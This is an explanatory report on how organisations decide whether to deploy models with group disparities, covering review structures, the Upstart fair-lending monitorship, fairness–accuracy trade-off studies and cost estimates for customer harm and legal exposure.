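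Suppose a fairer model would cost a lender $2 million in profit, and a finding of discrimination would cost it $30 million. If the executive making the decision thinks there is a 10% chance of such a finding, keeping the original model has an expected legal cost of $3 million, so the fairer model is cheaper. If the executive puts the chance at 3%, the expected legal cost is $900,000 and the original model is cheaper. The original model makes the same decisions about applicants in both cases.

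### When the memo replaces the search

Because a lender can defend a disparity as a business need, its staff have to look for a better model and also document why the bank needs the one it has. Documenting the need is easier, and some interviewees thought it had become the main job. One engineer said that many institutions want "a credible performance" of a search because they care mainly about satisfying the regulator.

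One lawyer's company often didn't test ordinary credit models. If a model used standard credit data, the company was confident it could defend the model as common practice, and it wasn't sure what it would change anyway. Another interviewee gave an example of a justification, that the lender had observed more defaults among Black applicants, but this doesn't show whether a fairer model exists.

Even an accurate memo can mislead an approver. If a lender counts an alternative as viable only when it performs exactly as well as the baseline, the staff can truthfully report that they found no viable alternative. An approver should ask how many models the team tried, which methods it used, how much performance loss it allowed, and how the closest rejected alternative compared.

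The memo is still worth having because it makes someone state a reason and creates a record that an examiner or a court can check. But it is a poor substitute for the search, and it is less useful as a record if nobody outside the company is likely to read it.

### Three ways to arrange authority

Organisations differ most in what happens when a reviewer objects:

| Arrangement | Effect of an objection | Who can still deploy the model |
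|---|---|---|
| Adviser | The decision-maker hears it and may ignore it | A business executive |
| Committee with a veto | The model stops at the review gate | Nobody, until the committee agrees |
| Named official who accepts the risk | The official receives it in writing | The official, by signing |

Lenders' fairness teams are clearly advisers, but Microsoft's arrangement is harder to classify. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), its Sensitive Uses programme reviews a product if foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The programme's staff give guidance to the product team, as advisers would, but the company also has some power to refuse. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*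 reported the company's claim that it had declined to build and deploy specific applications. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* includes Microsoft's statement that its Office of Responsible AI defines "restricted uses", which usually limit what teams may develop or deploy.

Microsoft handled more than 450 of these reviews from July 2025 to June 2026, out of more than 1,900 since 2019. Nearly 30% concerned systems built for a particular customer. About a tenth of those were in financial services and a fifth in healthcare and life sciences, or roughly 13 and 28 cases. The company breaks the reviews down by technology and customer but not by outcome, so the total doesn't measure how often reviewers get their way. Senior responsibility for the reviews rests with people who also run the business under review: a council of vice presidents from engineering, sales and other parts of the company,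 led by its president and its chief technology officer.

#### Hospital committees

Some hospitals review models in stages. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* describes how Duke Health, a US hospital system, sets checkpoints across four phases of an algorithm's life. In the first phase, developers test the model on past records. In the second, called "silent evaluation", the model makes predictions about new patients but clinicians do not use them. If a committee controls the checkpoints, the model stays out of use until the developers convince the committee that it should go ahead.

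Silent evaluation could be useful well beyond medicine. Amsterdam's welfare model developed new biases when the city tried it on live applications. A silent phase can show whom a model would flag before the flags affect anybody. To find out which flags are wrong, someone also has to establish the correct answer, and for welfare fraud that may require an investigation.

A committee's veto applies only to the models it reviews. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* describes a committee at UW Health, a hospital system in Wisconsin, that reviews models affecting clinical care or the allocation of hospital resources. The committee does not review a financial model that predicts whether a patient will pay, although such a model could easily produce disparities by race or income. It may also skip the AI in an approved medical device if the hospital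 can't modify the model and its performance is already well understood.

The UW Health committee requires the models it covers to be validated on the hospital's own data, even those from vendors. Its measures include accuracy, alarm rates, cost-effectiveness and fairness. A committee that considers these together could approve a model that does poorly on fairness but well on most of the others, so it may also need a minimum standard for fairness.

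#### The official who signs

In US federal agencies, an individual must sign to accept the risk of a high-impact use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires the agency to complete an impact assessment before deployment, documenting the purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the costs, and any planned steps against harms such as unlawful discrimination. Someone within the agency who was not involved in development then reviews the assessment for gaps, and the reviewer's comments go to the individual who will accept the risk.

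The reviewer cannot stop the deployment. But a written warning about a disparity, unlike informal advice, makes it hard for an official who signs off anyway to claim later that nobody knew.

The main weakness is that the official may want the project to succeed. OMB tells agencies to have risk accepted at the lowest appropriate level and encourages them to give that decision to whoever is accountable for the mission outcome. This person probably understands the model's benefits best, but also has the most to lose from a delay. The agency's chief AI officer, who sets up the independent review, has a similar conflict. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) redefines chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates", although they must also mitigate the risks of higher-impact AI.

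A chief AI officer can also waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must give written reasons, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid. The agency must normally publish a summary. Without a waiver, an agency must stop a high-impact use that does not comply. Agencies had until April 2026 to put the required practices in place.

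No study has compared how often these three arrangements prevent harm. In theory, the veto is the strongest because the model stays out of use if no one acts. The signature shows more clearly than the veto who was responsible, since a committee can spread the blame. An organisation could combine the two by letting a committee stop a model and requiring a senior executive to sign any decision to overrule the committee.

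### Who decides that a model needs review?

A team can avoid all of this if its model falls outside the category that requires review. Under the federal rules, AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. OMB presumes this includes AI used as a principal basis for screening federal job applicants, deciding on public loans, detecting benefit fraud or forecasting crime. An agency official can decide that a use does not meet the definition, but must give the chief AI officer written reasons, and the officer may reverse the decision.

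In August 2026, the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised agencies that most AI used to evaluate job applicants is not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM reasoned that if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the AI's work, the decision is based on the official's own judgement. OPM added that human oversight alone would not be enough. Its chief information officer said that agencies had been too cautious, treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

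Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to this part. He told FedScoop that a tool that assesses candidates and makes recommendations would "pretty logically" have a large influence on who gets hired, but the agency would not have to apply the minimum safeguards.

Anex-Ries has the better argument about disparities. Like DWP's caseworkers, an official who checks one applicant at a time cannot see whether the tool scores women or older people lower in general. To find out, the agency would need to run the pre-deployment test that it may now skip. OPM's reasoning is stronger for a tool that drafts a job announcement, because the official can read the whole output and correct it.

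### Bias results at AI companies

A bank can compare approval rates because its model does one task, but an AI laboratory's customers may use the same general-purpose model to screen job applicants, answer health questions and write software. Laboratories therefore test for bias on standard sets of questions or prompts. Someone can hold back a release over a poor result only if they have the authority to do so and the company's rules give them a reason.

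Companies have written their firmest release rules for dangers other than bias. Microsoft states in the OECD framework that it will pause development and deployment if it cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk found under its Frontier Governance Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework covers advanced capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, similarly required safeguards for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It did not cover bias, which OpenAI reported separately in its system cards, the documents that companies publish about a new model's tests and risks. The card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, included results from a benchmark that tests whether a model relies on stereotypes.

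Microsoft has added tests of "fair representation of people" to its internal benchmarking platform. But in its case study of two image generators, the key risks were explicit violence, nudity and child safety. The team found that a prompt such as "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce images of children even though the user had not asked for them, so it made the filter stricter, which also blocked some harmless images. The case study gives no example of a stereotyped image leading to a change, although image generators can easily associate a job or a crime with one group. For Microsoft's general-purpose model, MAI-Thinking-1, the main risks included harmful content, autonomous actions and cyber misuse.

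Bias can still come up when Microsoft reviews particular products or customer projects, because those that affect people's life opportunities go through a Sensitive Uses review. Copilot Cowork, one of Microsoft's office agents, refuses to profile people by protected characteristics or evaluate an individual employee's performance.

A laboratory's decision to release a general-purpose model is therefore weak evidence that the model is fair enough for a buyer's specific use. A bank that wanted to use one to assess loan applications would have to test its own decisions for disparities. The Federal Reserve would offer little help, because its new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI on the grounds that the technology is changing so fast. The regulators leave banks to choose suitable controls through their own risk management.

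### Automating the review

Companies with thousands of products cannot give each one a long human review. Microsoft assessed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, or about 48 a week. Its employees answer a few factual questions, and software then directs them to the requirements that apply. The company says it has added quality controls to check that assessments suit the product. So far, this process mainly automates the risk rating.

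In May 2025, NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments. Human reviewers had previously approved most changes before launch. Under the new system, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision listing the risks and the requirements it had to meet. Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complex issues. According to the documents, it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. In October 2025, Business Insider reported that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organisation as automated checks replaced manual reviews.

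Meta's reviews mostly concern privacy and harmful content. The same method would have a particular problem with disparities, because a team usually doesn't know that its model treats groups differently until somebody tests it. If the questionnaire asks whether the product is biased, the team can honestly answer no. A more useful questionnaire would ask what the model decides, about whom, and what happens to a person who gets the unfavourable result. The team knows these facts, and a simple rule could use them to send every model that affects jobs, credit or benefits to a human reviewer.

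An organisation can also measure how often the automated rating is wrong. Suppose the software rates 2,000 products a year as low-risk, and reviewers fully examine a random 200 of them. If 6 of the 200 turn out to have needed a full review, the error rate is about 3%, which suggests that around 60 products a year need a full review but would go without one if nobody sampled them. Without a random sample, the organisation would learn only about the mistakes that someone happened to notice.

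### Should reviewers be separate from builders?

With questionnaires, the people who build the product do part of the review themselves. Many US lenders instead separate the two jobs, with a "first line" that builds models and a "second line" that tests them, and only the second line can see demographic data. Several interviewees told Black and colleagues that the first line could not see the test results either. According to one engineer, builders whose model failed "would just be told to change the model" without being told how.

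Lenders keep data on race and ethnicity from the people who build the model partly for legal reasons. If the builders never see this data, they can't put it into the model, and the lender can more easily defend itself against a claim of disparate treatment. Many in the industry think that using demographic data at all during development is legally risky. Black and colleagues disagree, but many companies still base their rules on that view.

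Separation also helps because a developer who has spent months on a model, and whose manager is waiting for it, has reasons to accept a doubtful result. Repeated testing can also make the test less reliable. One lawyer's institution gives its builders an automatic bias estimator but limits how often they can run it. With 150 runs, a builder could change one input at a time and use the changes in disparity to work out which inputs reveal race. A builder could also keep adjusting the model until it passed by luck on that particular data.

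Keeping builders and reviewers strictly separate takes more work now that models are larger. When a model had a few dozen inputs, a builder could fairly easily make another version and send it back. With a complex model, each attempt takes much longer, and the second line first has to learn how the model works. One vendor said that a lender would need two complete modelling teams. One engineer left their company partly because they had made so little progress in getting data scientists to consider fairness during development.

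Banking regulators now insist less on separating reviewers from developers. Their 2011 guidance on model risk covered reporting lines, pay and reviewers' authority to challenge developers in detail, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Under the guidance that replaced it in April 2026, the quality of a validation depends on its rigour, not on organisational structure. The Federal Reserve also states that banks will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from the new guidance, which is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

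As a compromise, some lenders are trying a process in which the builders develop the best-performing model they can and then "draw a line", after which designated people in the same team test it for disparities. The results go to someone who understands the model, but the tester still works alongside the people who want it to pass.

Keeping the final test separate seems more important than keeping disparity results from the builders. Builders could see those results while they work, as far as the company's lawyers allow, and reviewers could then run the final test on applicants whose data the builders had never used. That would protect against self-interest and results that look good by chance, and builders would not have to guess at the disparities. The evidence for this is limited to practitioners' accounts of delays and frustration, since Black and colleagues did not compare the disparities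 that separated and combined teams ended up with.

A reviewer's independence is of little use without authority. The Federal Reserve advises banks to have "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get changes made. Many lenders' fairness teams are independent, but an executive can overrule them.

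## What a fairer model costs in accuracy and revenue

When executives overrule a fairness team, it is usually because they think the fairer model's utility loss is too large. Utility loss is how much worse the fairer model is than the baseline at what the organisation wants from it. For a lender, it could mean more defaults, fewer loans or less profit. Executives often see only a single figure for it, and the staff's choice of figure can determine whether the fairer model looks better or worse than the baseline.

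### Why the choice of measure matters

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a lender, and 1,000 of them would default. The lender earns $600 on each repaid loan and loses $5,000 on each default. Its baseline model approves 7,000 people, of whom 400 default. A fairer alternative approves 7,500, of whom 480 default.

| Measure | Baseline | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of applicants the model is right about) | 72.0% | 75.4% |
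| KS (how well the model separates defaulters from the rest) | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Profit | $1.96 million | $1.81 million |
| Loans made | 7,000 | 7,500 |

The alternative is more accurate because it refuses 420 fewer people who would have repaid and approves only 80 more who default. But each default cancels the earnings on more than eight good loans, so profit falls by about 8%. A company that earned a flat fee per loan would take in 7% more.

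Accuracy is the worst guide of the four. If the lender approved everyone, it would judge 90% of applicants correctly but make only $400,000 in profit.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (KS), a common measure of ranking quality, is the widest gap at any cut-off between the share of defaulters a model refuses and the share of repayers it refuses. The baseline refuses 60% of the people who would default and about 27% of those who would repay. Under the table's assumption that the gap is widest at the lender's own cut-off, its KS is 0.33. Another common measure, AUC, is the chance that the model gives a random defaulter a higher risk score than a random repayer. Neither measure accounts for money. AUC also falls when a model misranks two people whom the lender would approve anyway.

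Black and colleagues found that lenders have no standard way to compare a fairer model with the baseline. Some use AUC, some use KS or accuracy, and others forecast the dollars lost. An approver who hears that a fairer model is "2% worse" should therefore ask for an estimate of the loss in dollars and who would lose the money.

### Upstart agrees to outside testing

The fullest public record of a dispute over utility loss comes from Upstart, whose platform scores personal loan applicants for banks and investors. Its model uses applicants' education as well as their credit history. In February 2020, an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, concluded in a report that graduates of colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more than otherwise similar borrowers. Upstart disputed the findings.

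After talks with that group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, Upstart agreed in December 2020 to let Relman Colfax test its model and publish the results. Upstart paid for the work, its head of public policy, Nat Hoopes, said in American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?*

Before the testing began, Upstart had already switched from grouping colleges by their students' entrance test scores to grouping them by their graduates' average income. It had also adjusted the incomes so that colleges where one racial group made up at least 80% of students counted the same on average as other colleges.

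Because the AIR for Black applicants was still below 0.90, the monitor searched for a less discriminatory alternative. A computer retrained the model with many combinations of its existing inputs and many training settings, recording each version's error and disparities. Most candidates were either far less accurate or no fairer. For the rest, the monitor had to decide how much accuracy a fairer model could lose and still meet Upstart's business needs.

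### The uncertainty interval, step by step

Upstart judges its models by a confidential "Error Metric", which combines mistakes in predicting default and early repayment, both of which affect how much money an investor gets back.

The monitor's method starts from the fact that this error varies with the sample of loans used to measure it:

1. Divide past loans at random into five equal parts.
2. Train the model on four parts and measure its error on the fifth. Repeat until each part has served once as the test.
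3. Average the five errors.
4. Calculate the standard deviation of the five errors and divide it by √5. This gives the standard error, which estimates how much the average would vary with a different set of loans.

Suppose the five errors are 970, 990, 1,000, 1,010 and 1,030. Their average is 1,000 and their standard deviation is 22.4, so the standard error is 22.4 ÷ √5 = 10 points.

Upstart's real figures are secret, but Relman Colfax reported that the standard error was also 10 points. On similar loans, the average would therefore fall within 10 points of the reported figure about 68% of the time, and within 20 points about 95% of the time. The monitor treated an alternative as comparable if its average error was no more than 10 points above the baseline's. It considered 20 points but chose the narrower range, partly because the alternative's error was also uncertain.

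The reasoning is that Upstart deploys a model without knowing where in this range its performance will fall. Upstart must therefore consider any performance in the range good enough for its business, so it can hardly reject a fairer model over performance that falls within the same range.

One weakness is that the tolerance depends on how the company runs its tests. Upstart's own comparisons used at least 15 test results instead of five, and using that many would have shrunk the interval to about 5 points. The monitor thought that interval was probably too narrow because the repeated tests reused the same loans. The interval would also be wide for a lender with few past loans and very narrow for one with millions, even if an extra point of error cost both lenders the same amount per loan. The monitor did not propose 10 points as a fixed threshold for future models.

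### Two fairer models

The monitor concentrated on two of the alternatives:

| Change from the baseline | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Within the 10-point interval? | Yes | No |
| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lending partners | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Partners' annual rate of return | −0.45 percentage points | −1.27 percentage points |
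| AIR | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group |

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart replaced the baseline before the analysis was finished. The monitor would not have recommended Model 4, but did not rule it out entirely because the model's extra error was still within the wider 20-point range.

Upstart would directly gain from either alternative because it earns a fee on each loan. Its partners, the banks and investors who fund the loans, would bear the losses. More loans would produce less total profit, so the average profit per loan would fall by about 7% under Model 2 and 21% under Model 4. The partners could take their money elsewhere, which would eventually hurt Upstart too.

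The profit estimates probably overstate the loss, because the simulation assumed that the baseline's predictions were correct. Suppose the baseline gives an applicant a 30% chance of default and the alternative gives 15%. If the lender approves the loan using the alternative, the simulation still assigns it a 30% risk, even if 15% is closer to the truth. In a separate check on loans from 2017 and early 2018, all three models predicted too many defaults, and Model 4 overpredicted the least. Some loans that the simulation counted as losses might therefore have been profitable.

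The monitor also compared how well the models predicted default alone, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Model 2 matched the baseline at every level of risk, which suggests that much of its extra error came from predicting early repayment. Investors lose interest income when borrowers repay early, but errors in predicting this are no reason to think that Model 2 would lend to more people who cannot repay. Model 4 wrongly labelled fewer good borrowers as likely defaulters but missed more of the people who did default.

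The monitor never checked whether Model 2 predicted risk much less accurately for one group, although its rules excluded any alternative that did. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2025), in *Differential Validity in Fair Lending*, argue that such differences in accuracy are a separate kind of disparity, which approval rates do not reveal. A model could raise a group's approval rate while getting worse at identifying which people in that group will repay.

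### What happened on later loans

A model's performance usually changes when the economy and the applicants change, so a gap measured in development may not last. To test this, the monitor trained two models on about four years of loans from before December 2018. The baseline used all of Upstart's inputs, while the alternative left some out and had smaller disparities for Black borrowers.

The alternative's error was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period that neither model had trained on. It was only 0.4 points worse on loans from the first quarter of 2019, and the alternative did better in two of the five subsets. The gap may have narrowed because the extra inputs had captured patterns specific to the earlier years.

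Relman Colfax interpreted the result "with some caution" for three reasons. The test used a simplified version of Upstart's model. The monitor had chosen which inputs to remove using data on loans up to early 2021, so the alternative model benefited from information that would not have been available in 2018. And the data covered only people whose loans Upstart had approved.

The test also covers only one pair of models, neither of them Model 2, and only the quarter immediately after the training period. It shows that an 8.9-point gap can almost disappear, but not how often that happens.

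### Why Upstart and the monitor never agreed

Upstart objected that the monitor was making the wrong comparison. Some samples of loans are harder to predict than others, and this affects both models. Upstart therefore measured the difference between the two models on each sample, as in this invented example:

| Sample | Baseline error | Alternative error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 970 | 975 | 5 |
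| 2 | 990 | 994 | 4 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,005 | 5 |
| 4 | 1,010 | 1,014 | 4 |
| 5 | 1,030 | 1,036 | 6 |
| Average | 1,000 | 1,004.8 | 4.8 |

The differences between the two models' errors vary very little, even though the errors themselves vary a lot. The standard error of the differences is about 0.4 points, so the alternative is clearly less accurate, although its average falls well within the monitor's 10-point interval.

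The monitor, Relman Colfax, replied that a real difference can be too small to matter. It warned that if an alternative had to match the baseline exactly, a lender would rarely if ever adopt one, and the lender's testing could become "window-dressing".

Upstart was right about how to tell which model is more accurate, and the monitor was right that this does not show whether the difference matters. But the uncertainty interval is also a poor way to judge that. A shop whose sales vary by $1,000 a day would still lose money if a new supplier charged it $200 more every day. Better ways to judge whether 4.8 points matter are to estimate their effect on profit and to check whether they persist on later loans. For Upstart, the profit estimate suggests a moderate loss and the later-loans test suggests almost none, but both have serious flaws.

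Upstart typically replaced its model only if the new one was at least 1 point better, to justify the cost of the update. It therefore apparently considered 4.8 points worth having.

Upstart also argued that its business was different from a bank's because it depends on money from investors, who are very sensitive to the accuracy of its predictions. Hoopes told American Banker that bank regulators had not signaled that they were comfortable with less accurate predictions of default, and recalled the subprime mortgage crisis. Stephen Hayes, who led the monitor's legal team, replied that models are often far off when applied to new populations. He said that if you think half a percentage point on a development metric will decide whether a lender makes a profit, you are "probably kidding yourself".

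The law did not settle the argument. Under the official commentary on the US credit rule, as the monitor quoted it in 2022, the test was whether a less disparate method could "reasonably" achieve the business need "as well", but the commentary set no numerical threshold. Some courts have required an alternative to be "equally effective", though one said this does not mean identical. The monitor thought a court was likely to accept Model 2 but conceded that it could side with Upstart.

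The monitorship ended in March 2024 with this question unresolved, although Upstart had adopted nearly all of the other recommendations. Upstart now tests for disparate impact before every model update and searches for alternatives whenever the AIR is below 0.90, but it planned to use its newest debiasing method for disparate impact only when the AIR is below 0.80, because of the operating cost. Upstart says its stricter approach can still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

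The company also proposed a special lending programme that would offer lower rates to disadvantaged groups, based on where applicants lived. The monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to endorse it.

Both sides in this dispute argued about the tolerance after the monitor had found a model whose acceptability depended on it. An approver can reduce that problem by setting the acceptable loss in money before the search begins, when nobody knows which model the limit will favour.

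### How much loss do other lenders accept?

Lenders' tolerance for lost performance ranges from nothing to about 5%. A former regulator told Black and colleagues that several companies were "0 change", meaning they rejected any alternative that performed even slightly worse. One vendor said modellers would argue that a change of 0.000001 in the AUC was meaningful. Other companies accept a loss of 1% or 2%. Relman Colfax gives a 5% fall in KS as an example of a lender's limit.

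How much accuracy a lender is willing to lose can by itself determine which model it chooses. Another vendor described a baseline with a KS of 0.50 and three alternatives with 0.49, 0.48 and 0.40, or 2%, 4% and 20% lower. A lender with a 5% limit could choose either of the first two, a lender with a 2% limit could choose only the first, and some modellers would reject all three.

Defenders of zero tolerance appeal to profit. One lawyer said, "I don't think we have to make unprofitable decisions." But a less profitable model can still be profitable. The monitor estimated that Upstart's partners would have kept about 96% of their expected profit with Model 2.

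#### Is ordinary ageing a fair comparison?

Some practitioners complained that lenders are inconsistent. All models become less accurate as the population changes, and lenders often let performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain. One vendor asked why lenders accept a loss of that size as a model ages but not to reduce a disparity.

The comparison is a good argument against refusing to accept any loss in performance. A lender that runs a model for months at 4% below its original performance cannot plausibly claim that a 0.1% loss would stop the model from meeting its business needs.

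Lenders' tolerance of ageing models is a weaker argument for accepting a 5% loss from a fairer model. A lender keeps an ageing model when rebuilding it would cost more than the small losses it causes. If two finished models are ready to deploy, the lender can avoid the loss by choosing the more accurate one.

The two losses also add up. Suppose a model loses 0.5% of its original performance each month, and the lender rebuilds it when it has lost 5%. The baseline model needs rebuilding after ten months. An alternative that starts 2% lower falls to the same level after six, so the lender must rebuild more often or let performance fall further.

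When choosing between finished models, lenders sometimes prefer a simpler one because it is cheaper to run or easier to explain to customers. If a lender gave up 1% of performance for one of those reasons, it would need a good explanation for refusing to give up 1% to reduce a disparity.

### How often is there a trade-off?

The fairer model doesn't have to be worse at something, although so far it always has been. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani reported in 2021 that they had found only negligible trade-offs between fairness and accuracy in machine learning for public policy. Their work became a standard reference for the view that organisations can sometimes reduce disparities without losing accuracy. Newer studies support that view when the improvement in fairness is modest or the baseline model is poor, but larger corrections often reduce accuracy.

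#### Retraining the same model

A lender can sometimes find a fairer model just by training again. Training usually involves some randomness, such as which records the model learns from, so each run produces a slightly different model. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) trained about 4 million models on public data about income, employment and mortgages. For each data set and type of model, they compared the gap in selection rates between white people and everyone else across models.

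The highest and lowest disparities often differed by about 20%, while accuracy usually differed by less than 5%. Choosing the model with the smallest disparity would typically have reduced accuracy very little. The main exception was one type of model trained on the mortgage data, where it could have reduced accuracy by about 5%.

These models were much smaller than a real lender's. Each trained on part of a sample of only 3,000 records, while lenders may use hundreds of thousands or millions. Hays and colleagues expect models trained on more data to differ less from one another, which would leave less to gain from retraining.

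Sceptics of these searches object that they could go on forever, since the next model might always be fairer. Hays and colleagues answer this with a stopping rule. After training t models, a developer can calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next one will beat the best so far:

limit = 1 − ((t − 1)/α + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

Here α is the accepted risk that the limit is wrong. With α at 5%, the limit is about 11% after 61 models and 1.8% after 501. The developer multiplies this limit by the most that the disparity could still fall. If the smallest disparity so far is 10 percentage points, one more model will reduce it by at most 1.1 points on average after 61 models, and 0.18 points after 501. The developer stops when that gain is no longer worth the cost of training another model.

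The limit is deliberately cautious. In the experiments, the true gain from another model had fallen to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models. Training all 4 million models cost about $165, though a lender's larger models would cost far more. An approver can use the rule to check a team's claim that it has searched enough. The rule covers only one training procedure, however, so a different set of inputs could still produce a fairer model.

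Retraining also changes who gets a loan. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) derives the probability that a person's result will differ between two equally accurate models. The fairer model may therefore reject someone the baseline would have approved, even if it is just as accurate.

#### Larger corrections

The loss of accuracy becomes easier to see when developers push for a bigger reduction in disparity. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) tested this on four standard data sets by gradually giving fairness more weight during training. Accuracy stayed fairly stable at first, then dropped noticeably as the fairness gains grew. The results were erratic on the smallest data set, which has 1,000 records.

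Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested a tool that sets separate decision cut-offs for each group after training. Across eight evaluations in fields such as lending, healthcare and education, the results depended largely on the size of the initial gap between groups.

The tool narrowed the gap in 9 of 14 cases where selection rates had differed by more than 20 percentage points. It also narrowed the gap in the other five once Narla either excluded very small groups or chose the cut-offs on separate data. Where selection rates had differed by less than 5 points, the tool widened the gap in 3 of 4 cases, so correcting a nearly equal model can make it less equal.

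If such a tool lowers accuracy, some of the loss may have nothing to do with fairness. The tool chose cut-offs that maximised balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to people with and without the trait, however many are in each group. In the evaluations where Narla calculated a loss, it was the change in ordinary accuracy. If only 10% of people have the trait, a change that improves balanced accuracy can easily reduce ordinary accuracy. An approver should check that the team trained and judged both models by the same measure before blaming the loss on fairness.

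#### Better data and weaker baselines

Accuracy and fairness are most likely to improve together when the existing model lacks useful information. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) studied US property taxes using 26 million home sales. Local officials estimate what each home is worth and tax it accordingly. When they have little information, they tend to overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones.

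For example, an official might value a $100,000 home at $150,000 and a $500,000 home at $450,000. The first owner would pay 50% too much tax and the second 10% too little. If better data moved the estimates to $110,000 and $490,000, both would be more accurate and the tax would be fairer.

Smith and colleagues first compared models that used three characteristics of each home with models that used more. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 of 2,059 counties, and both improved in 907 of those. The researchers then added neighbourhood data from the census to officials' existing valuations. There were significant changes in 238 of 1,619 counties, and both measures improved in 229 of those.

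These results may not carry over to lending, mainly because fairness means something different there. A perfect property valuation is also perfectly fair, since each owner pays in proportion to the home's value, but a perfect prediction of default could still produce an AIR below 1 if one group defaulted more often. Smith and colleagues note that most settings where researchers have found a trade-off involve yes-or-no predictions, as loan approvals do.

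Even in property tax, more accurate valuations don't always make the tax fairer. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their valuations at four times the rate of owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals can correct real errors and still make the tax less fair overall, because they mostly lower wealthier owners' bills.

Lending has a similar problem with missing information. Caro and colleagues note that credit reports often contain less data on historically disadvantaged groups, which makes it harder to identify the members who would repay. A lender that found better data on these groups could approve more of their members without taking on more defaults.

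Upstart told American Banker that its model approved 116% more Black applicants than a more traditional model would, at interest rates 36% lower. If those figures are right, replacing the traditional model involved no trade-off between fairness and access to affordable credit. Upstart and its monitor did dispute a trade-off between fairness and accuracy, but it appeared only when the baseline was Upstart's own highly tuned model, and the search for alternatives used no new data.

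## Harm to customers, legal exposure and damage to reputation

The approver has to weigh the estimated lost profit against the consequences of leaving the disparity in place. People often treat three of these consequences as one. Harm to customers falls on the people the model treats worse, who may be refused a loan, charged a higher interest rate or visited by an investigator. Legal exposure is what the organisation may have to pay or change if someone brings a claim. Reputational damage is the business and trust the organisation loses if the public hears about the disparity.

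A biased model harms customers, while the organisation that uses it faces the legal exposure and damage to reputation. A model can therefore harm thousands of people and pose little risk to the organisation, so a "low risk" rating in a review is ambiguous unless the reviewer states who faces the risk.

### How to estimate each cost

The usual estimates are simple products:

- harm = people affected × average severity, with extra weight for harm that nobody can undo
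- legal exposure = chance of a claim × cost of the claim
- reputational damage = chance of publicity × custom and trust lost

Suppose a lender's model refuses 2,000 more creditworthy applicants a year than a fairer alternative would. Of these, 1,500 borrow $10,000 elsewhere for three years at 25% interest instead of 20%. Each pays about $935 more, which adds up to $1.4 million. The other 500 go without a loan, and the harm to them is much harder to express in dollars.

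The lender's lawyers think there is a 3% chance of a claim that would cost $10 million, so the expected legal cost is $300,000. Its managers think there is a 2% chance of bad publicity that would drive away 5,000 customers, each worth $400 in profit, which adds $40,000 for a total of $340,000. If the fairer model would reduce profit by $500,000, an executive who counts only the company's own costs will keep the original, but counting the harm to applicants as well reverses the decision.

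Severity is the hardest part of the first estimate. An employer cannot restore a career someone might have had in the way that a lender can refund excess interest. Averages also hide the worst cases. The typical delay for a legitimate claimant referred by the DWP model is one day, which is minor for most people but serious for someone with no money for food.

The documented cases suggest which figures an organisation is likely to have:

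| Figure | What the organisation usually knows |
|---|---|
| People affected | A fair estimate, if it has group data and has tested the model |
| Severity | Little, because refused applicants leave and their later costs do not appear in its records |
| Chance of a claim | A lawyer's judgement, based on few cases |
| Cost of a claim | A rough range from past settlements |
| Chance of publicity | A guess |
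| Custom and trust lost | Very little |

Approvers may treat a cost without a figure as zero. Even Relman Colfax did not quantify how a fairer model would benefit Upstart's reputation. An approver can instead ask for a range and for the value at which the decision would change. In the example, if the lender considers only its own costs, it should switch models when the chance of a claim is above 4.6%. Few lawyers could confidently distinguish a 3% chance from a 4.6% chance, so the lender's own costs don't clearly settle the decision.

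### What legal exposure cost one lender

Earnest Operations, a student loan company, agreed in July 2025 to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million in a settlement. The state alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact and had trained them on arbitrary human decisions (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025).

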